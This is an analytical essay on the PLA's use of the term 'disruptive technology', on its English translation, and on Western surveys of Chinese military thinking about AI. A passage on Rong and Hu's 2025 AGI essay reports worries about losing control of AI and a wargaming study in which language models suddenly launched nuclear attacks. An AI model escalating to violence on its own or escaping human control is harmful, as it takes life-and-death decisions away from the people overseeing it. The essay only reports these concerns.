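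A realistic trial would help decide between the two views. A drone swarm would attack a moving, defended carrier group several hundred kilometres away, under heavy jamming, after the attacker had lost some of its satellites and command posts. If the swarm still found and hit the carrier, and the total cost, including getting the drones there, was much lower than that of the defence, the PLA's argument would be much stronger. If the attack failed once the large radars and relays were gone, Jia and Wang would look right. Reliable tracking of mobile launchers or submarines would be evidence on the nuclear question, as would a nuclear power adopting launch on warning because it no longer trusts its forces to survive.

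The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it relies heavily on simulation. The *PLA Daily* article *积极推动数智时代军事理论创新* (2026) ("Actively Promoting Innovation in Military Theory in the Digital-Intelligent Age") recommends replaying battles in virtual environments to test hypotheses. This is useful, but the results depend on programmers' assumptions, such as how well a sensor performs.

Procurement so far also gives some support to Jia and Wang's view. In the same article in which they praise cheap drones, Long and colleagues praise an exercise in early 2026 in which the *Hainan*, a large amphibious assault ship, combined intelligence from the army, air force and rocket force. They call the ship a mobile brain for fighting at sea, though it is the type of key node that a swarm is supposed to make obsolete.

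### The term leaves the military passage

Official planners briefly gave disruptive technology a prominent place in defence. In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan, published that November, whose passage on modernising weapons called for faster development of "strategic, frontier and disruptive technologies". The phrase repeats Xi's formula of August 2017 and was apparently new to the military part of a five-year plan. The full plan of March 2021 kept it and also called for a supply of disruptive technologies in its section on future industries, so it used the term in both military and civilian contexts.

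At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called for a larger share of "new-domain and new-quality combat forces" (新域新质作战力量) and faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. He did not mention disruptive technology in his passage on the military. New domains include space, cyberspace and the deep sea. Bao and colleagues had already used the label "new-quality" in 2018.

The 15th Five-Year Plan confirmed the change. In October 2025 the Central Committee issued its proposals for the plan, which covers 2026–30 (中共中央 2025). In the military passage, under the heading "advanced combat power" (先进战斗力), it called for more new-quality forces, ready for combat and integrated with the rest of the PLA. It also called for unmanned, intelligent forces, the means to counter them, and upgrades to traditional forces. The 2020 proposals had called for disruptive technologies, but in 2025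 the Committee asked the PLA to speed up defence innovation and put "advanced technology" (先进技术) into use faster. The full plan, which legislators approved in March 2026, has the same wording.

"New-quality combat forces" only partly displaced 颠覆性技术, which refers to technologies rather than forces. The section's heading refers to the PLA's centenary goal for 2027, which was close enough that planners had good reason to emphasise usable forces over inventions that were still years away. The military's detailed plans are secret, so the omission does not prove that the PLA has stopped funding disruptive research.

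Meanwhile, civilian use of the term grew. In September 2023, Xi introduced "new-quality productive forces" (新质生产力), meaning an economy driven by advanced technology. That December, the party's annual economic conference called for developing these forces by using disruptive and frontier technologies to create new industries. In the passage on civilian science in its 2025 proposals, the Central Committee asked for better conditions for "original and disruptive innovation" (原创性、颠覆性创新).

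The March 2026 plan, printed in 湖北日报 (2026), the *Hubei Daily*, calls for stronger work on "basic, frontier and disruptive technologies" in its section on future industries. The phrase is almost the same as Xi's military formula, with "basic" in place of "strategic". The industries include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied intelligence", which is AI in robots and other machines. Planners cover other uses of AI in a separate programme to spread it through the economy.

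The plan still connects the civilian and military terms. It calls for new-quality productive forces and new-quality combat power to merge and drive each other forward, with a "green channel" to bring frontier civilian research into the military. It also uses 颠覆 in its older political sense in the chapter on national security, where it promises to crack down on infiltration, sabotage, subversion (颠覆) and separatism by hostile forces.

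### Advantage and danger, 2025 and 2026

While planners were moving the word out of the military passage, two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University made the strongest military use of it yet. Their essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), appeared in the *PLA Daily* in January 2025 and discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so his opinion on war and computers carries some weight.

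Rong and Hu argue that AGI's "disruptive nature is entirely different", replying to the view, similar to Jia and Wang's, that AI is only an enabler. They say AGI would speed up science as well as improve weapons, and they expect it to change the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

Most of the essay is about the dangers. AGI might reduce the miscalculations that lead to war, but it might also make leaders overconfident. If it favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first, which is the opposite of what Jia and Wang conclude. AGI also creates a dilemma for deterrence. It frightens an enemy less if people keep control over firing, but if they give up that control, machines decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu cite a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They attribute the study to Cornell University, probably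 because Cornell hosts the website where it first appeared. Most of the researchers were from other universities. Rong and Hu also repeat a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that he knows of no case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

They advise embracing AGI boldly but cautiously, and preparing for an enemy to use it in a surprise attack. Their argument is loose in places, particularly where they treat today's language models as a form of AGI. The essay's English translator found no follow-up in PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. The essay is good evidence that senior PLA scholars had thought about losing control of AI, but much weaker evidence of a policy.

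The defence ministry has also warned about losing control of AI, in a more political setting. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that unrestricted military AI could erode ethical restraints and get out of control, and might bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*. Jiang said that people must remain in charge and that China opposed using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance.

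The ministry's English version makes a firmer commitment than the Chinese, adding that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Jiang directed the warning at the United States and did not call AI disruptive. In the same week, the new five-year plan called for faster development of China's own unmanned, intelligent forces. The warning and the plan are compatible if people keep control of those forces, but Jiang did not explain how the PLA would ensure that.

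By autumn 2026 the *PLA Daily* was treating AI mainly as an advantage that the PLA still had to learn to use. *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military Rules before Algorithms") warned on 1 October that better technology does not automatically produce better fighting, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. Krajewski had made much the same point about the Blitzkrieg in 2013. On 12 October, Long and colleagues called AI-enabled unmanned forces a key variable in winning future wars, but insisted that people are always behind the machines.

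These articles do not use 颠覆性技术 in their headlines or opening arguments. They more often use "reshape" (重塑), "transform" (变革) and especially "enable" (赋能). 赋能 appears in the titles of 解放军报's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A Brief Analysis of How AI Enables"), from 3 November, and Li Shuwu's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026) ("Intelligent Technology Enables the Application of Military Theory"), published two weeks later. Jia and Wang use the same word, which Rong and Hu had called inadequate for AGI. The wording has become more modest, but the 3 November article still describes AI as changing how wars are won in unprecedented ways.

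## How the term was translated and read abroad, 2017 to 2026

Most foreign readers know these Chinese texts only in English. Translators usually render 颠覆性技术 as "disruptive technology", the American term it came from, so readers cannot tell from the translation that Chinese writers had broadened its meaning.

Readers who know Christensen will expect a cheap, second-rate product that slowly becomes good enough. That describes a drone swarm fairly well, but not a hypersonic missile. Readers who know the phrase from business advertising may dismiss it as a boast. "Disrupt" also has an ordinary military sense, which can refer to a temporary interruption. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt a natural gas pipeline for days to weeks, whereas 颠覆 suggests a lasting change.

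"Subversive technology" would be closer to the dictionary meaning of 颠覆 and would keep its political sense of a threat to whoever is in power. But in English it sounds like equipment for spies or dissidents, and it would make a plan for new fighter aircraft look like a plan to undermine foreign governments. "Overturning technology" avoids this problem and keeps the idea that top and bottom change places, but it is awkward English and hides the term's American origin, which Chinese authors know well. Jia and Wang, like Liu and colleagues, use "disruptive" when they write the term in English.

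"Disruptive" is therefore hard to avoid for the technology, but "overturn" is often better for the verb. In 2017 two professors at the PLA's National Defense University published a newspaper article on how quantum technology would 颠覆 the form of future war. Elsa Kania translates the verb as "disrupt" in her notes for The Strategy Bridge, but it is hard to picture what disrupting a form of war would involve. "Overturn" makes the professors' claim and its scale clearer.

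### Overtaking on the bend

The driving metaphor 弯道超车 ("overtaking on a bend") has been harder to translate because English has no set phrase for it. The faster car stays in front on a straight road but has to slow down at a bend, where a bold driver behind may get past. The metaphor therefore implies a rival, a short opportunity and some danger.

In the same September 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge, Kania wrote that the PLA sought to overtake the American military by "cutting corners". In English this means skimping on care or breaking rules to save effort, so a reader could easily conclude that the PLA planned to skip testing or steal designs. Kania gave the literal meaning, overtaking someone around a bend, only in a note.

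When Kania translated Liu Guozhi's use of the metaphor that year, she wrote of changing paradigms instead. This removes the suggestion of cheating, but it also removes the idea of overtaking a rival. Liu appears to want a new theory of war, when he was talking about getting past a stronger competitor.

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, quotes Liu as calling AI a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". This translation restores the racing metaphor and adds in brackets the object that "overtake" needs in English. "Bend" would be slightly better than "curve" because it suggests a road, while "curve" may remind readers of a graph or exam grades.

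In June 2024, American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a Terms and Translations Working Group, according to the Department of War. It was meant to help each side understand key terms the other uses in defence talks.

### How "disruptive" reached Washington

Kania was one of the main people who brought this vocabulary into English-language analysis. On 23 February 2017 she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her written testimony, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania 2017), is mostly an inventory of Chinese drones, organized by military service. In a shorter part on AI, she wrote, "Evidently, the PLA recognizes the disruptive potential of artificial intelligence in warfare."

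Kania used "disruptive" in her testimony as an analyst's description, not as a translation of a Chinese term. She cited no Chinese text for the word, and she was not repeating Liu's warning about disrupting or being disrupted, which the *PLA Daily* published two weeks later. The word fairly described what some PLA writers thought, and Chen Hanghui had used the Chinese word in a headline the year before.

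The same thing happens in Kania's article in The Strategy Bridge. She usually puts the Chinese in brackets after a term she translates, as with "strategic frontier" (战略前沿) technologies, but she repeatedly uses "disruptive" without the Chinese. An English reader cannot tell whether the PLA called these technologies disruptive or Kania did.

Kania treated 智能化 differently, explaining in a note that she could have translated it as "smart" but chose "intelligentization" to match a PLA journal and to echo "informatization". The word is awkward but clearly a technical term. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) used "intelligent warfare", which is smoother but could also mean war fought cleverly.

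"Disruptive" reads so naturally in English, where business writers have long used it as a compliment, that even specialists can lose track of what the term referred to. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, write that China's 2017 AI plan describes AI as a disruptive technology that will bring revolutionary advances in the economy, science and defence. The plan does promise great benefits, but it uses the label in its passage on AI's risks.

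### The "first" use in 2020

The Chinese term reached a wider audience in November 2020, when Beijing published the Communist Party's proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan. *China-US rivalry*, a *South China Morning Post* article by Huang and Liu, reported that the document used "disruptive technologies" for military development "for the first time". This was correct in comparison with the previous five-year plan, but the idea was not new to the Chinese military. Xi Jinping had given the PLA almost the same formula in 2017.

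Huang and Liu explain disruptive technologies as "those that fundamentally change the status quo", which is closer to the meaning of 颠覆 than to Christensen's definition. Their translation of the full formula, "strategic forward-looking disruptive technologies", is less helpful because it suggests that each technology must be all three. Xi's 2017 version separates the adjectives with commas, so a technology could presumably qualify by being any one of the three.

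The military observers they consulted listed many candidates, including sixth-generation fighters, lasers, rail guns, quantum radar, new stealth materials, autonomous combat robots, orbital spacecraft and powered exoskeletons. Like Bao and colleagues two years before, the observers thought mainly of machines. They did not list AI by name, though the robots would need it.

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military probably reach more officials than any specialist study. According to Andrew Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), the edition of 23 December 2025 is the 25th and focuses on new developments, omitting most of the general background. Its executive summary lists military AI alongside biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. The edition also describes the PLA as "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames.

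The Pentagon reports' main claims about AI are practical and don't depend on it overturning anything. The report quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) says that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024. It says such models could write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda to its audience. According to the previous year's edition, Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to produce convincing foreign content, a shortage that generative AI might make up for.

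The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), covering the same report, said that American restrictions on advanced processors had constrained China's AI industry, although smugglers had probably supplied companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei with some American chips.

### Does the PLA expect too much of AI?

Some American experts think that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses and exaggerate its abilities. To check this, Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023 (*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization, including 40 on military decisions and 27 on unmanned weapons.

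The papers identify many risks. Machine learning often needs labelled examples, but intercepted messages and reconnaissance data arrive without labels, and the enemy will have planted some of them. A language model asked about a military subject outside its training data gives more or less random answers. Unmanned weapons might escape control, or fighting might move too fast for political leaders to follow, turning a crisis into a war.

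Even so, Takagi thinks the PLA is betting heavily on AI. Some writers expect AI to create a new form of war in which the old problems no longer matter. One compared these problems to the horse manure on London's streets, which disappeared when cars replaced horses. A related slogan is that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them.

The manure argument is weak because it could excuse any fault in any technology. Cars got rid of the manure because they worked, but the dispute is about whether military AI will work. Takagi gives historical examples on both sides. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers wrongly thought that bombers alone could win wars. German officers were right to develop the Blitzkrieg in the same decade, even though tanks were still primitive.

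Takagi makes one important mistake in stating that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization. Xi called for it there, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan began their survey that day. The PLA had therefore been discussing the idea under official instructions for five years before Takagi's articles appeared.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organisation CNA, collected 52 articles published in six outlets between October 2017 and December 2020. PLA-affiliated organisations published three-quarters of them. The writers disagreed about what intelligentized warfare was. Most expected people to stay in command, especially at the highest level, while a minority thought that war would become so fast and complex that machines would replace them completely. The PLA does not seem to have thought AI could do everything, since nobody in the sample proposed it as a cure for the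 "five incapables", the PLA's phrase for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

Bresnick, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. They worried about poor data, inadequate sensors, insecure networks, weak testing and AI that commanders could not trust. Many thought the PLA was behind the American military.

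Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so their contents cannot show how common such doubts were. It is more informative that a little under half of the 130 articles discussed obstacles at all. Bresnick also treats a recommendation as a sign of weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but engineers in every country recommend improvements such as better sensors, so this approach probably makes the authors look somewhat more worried than they were.

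The most recent survey, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American think tank RAND, also found Chinese military analysts cautious about AI. It reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals and military news, and concluded that the analysts do not see AI as a "silver bullet". They feared, for example, that an AI system would trap commanders in an "information cocoon", where they see only what fits the patterns it has already found. The survey found concepts for faster decisions and cooperating machines, but no evidence of working applications. Reports on logistics and training were more concrete.

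Puranen and Kukkola, who compared Chinese and Russian writing from January 2014 to October 2024, describe a much bolder PLA. They identified six core assumptions on the Chinese side. Five cover robots, command networks, more flexible units, the enemy's thinking and peacetime pressure. The sixth is that AI will change military power itself, so China might "leap" from behind to the front. Russian authors mostly saw AI as a useful tool and worried more about its dangers.

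Looking for shared assumptions tends to hide disagreements. For example, Puranen and Kukkola cite Jia and Wang on the low cost of unmanned weapons, although Jia and Wang concluded that AI only improves existing forces.

The surveys also disagree because they cover different kinds of writing. Newspaper theorists are supposed to imagine future wars, while engineers write about radar and missing data. Most of the journals Wang and colleagues used are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which probably explains why they found so little on escalation or uncontrolled AI. Takagi found both subjects in the *PLA Daily* for 2023, and the same newspaper published Rong and Hu's essay on AGI during the period Wang and colleagues covered.

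PLA writers know the main weaknesses of military AI, so the charge of ignorance is wrong. They may still be too confident that someone will fix these weaknesses in time, and published articles are poor evidence of how much the PLA's planners share that confidence.

### What published texts can prove

Analysts of the PLA depend on speeches, newspapers and journals because its plans are secret. A general may be promoting his own organisation, as Liu had reason to do, and someone writing a newspaper essay may know nothing about classified programmes. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that such articles may not represent official policy, and Bresnick does not claim that the writers have any influence. Under censorship, writers may leave out their doubts and the state can remove whole publications, so the surviving texts may be more optimistic than the people who wrote them.

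Quotation can distort the picture further. Takagi found an argument in the *PLA Daily* that AI might soon outdo most commanders, since it had beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam. In the same year, the newspaper also published the view that humans would remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. An analyst could quote either one accurately and, by quoting it alone, give a misleading account of the PLA. The first is more likely to make headlines, although passing a law exam is very weak evidence that a machine can command troops.

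Surveys reduce this danger but do not remove it. Takagi counts articles by subject but mostly attributes opinions to "some" or "many" articles. Their interpretations can also be wrong. Some writers in the CNA sample argued that AI would make it easier to strike first, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan take as a sign that the PLA may want to do so. The writers may equally have meant it as a warning, as Rong and Hu did when they made a similar point in 2025.

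The best reply to the sceptics is that some official wording has consequences. Puranen and Kukkola explain that PLA and Party leaders base China's military strategic guidelines on their definition of the current "form of warfare" (战争形态) and on a "primary strategic direction", the place where they most expect to fight. The guidelines then shape how the PLA prepares for war, so an officer who wants money for a project has a strong incentive to show that it fits them.

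This is a good argument for taking repeated official phrases seriously, but it does not favour the boldest reading. The current guidelines still define the form of warfare as informatized, and the strategic direction is towards Taiwan and the South China Sea. The argument is also weaker for 颠覆性技术, because the term is loose enough to justify a budget and outsiders cannot learn from it what the money will buy.

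Sometimes a project predates the policy wording linked to it. Huang and Liu list sixth-generation fighters among the technologies the 2020 proposals might promote, but they also report that a senior aerospace executive said in 2019 that development was already under way. The 2020 wording may therefore have helped the programme, but it did not start it. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes in December 2024, according to the Department of War.

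Wang and colleagues recommend watching what the PLA does as well as what its writers publish. They suggest following exercises, purchases from outside companies, and transfers of personnel to civilian projects where they can learn to work with AI. They also point to the Information Support Force, which the PLA created in April 2024 to run its networks, and to the unmanned units in the Beijing parade of September 2025. A contract at least shows that someone in the PLA was willing to pay, but a parade is weak evidence because it cannot show whether the machines would work under jamming.
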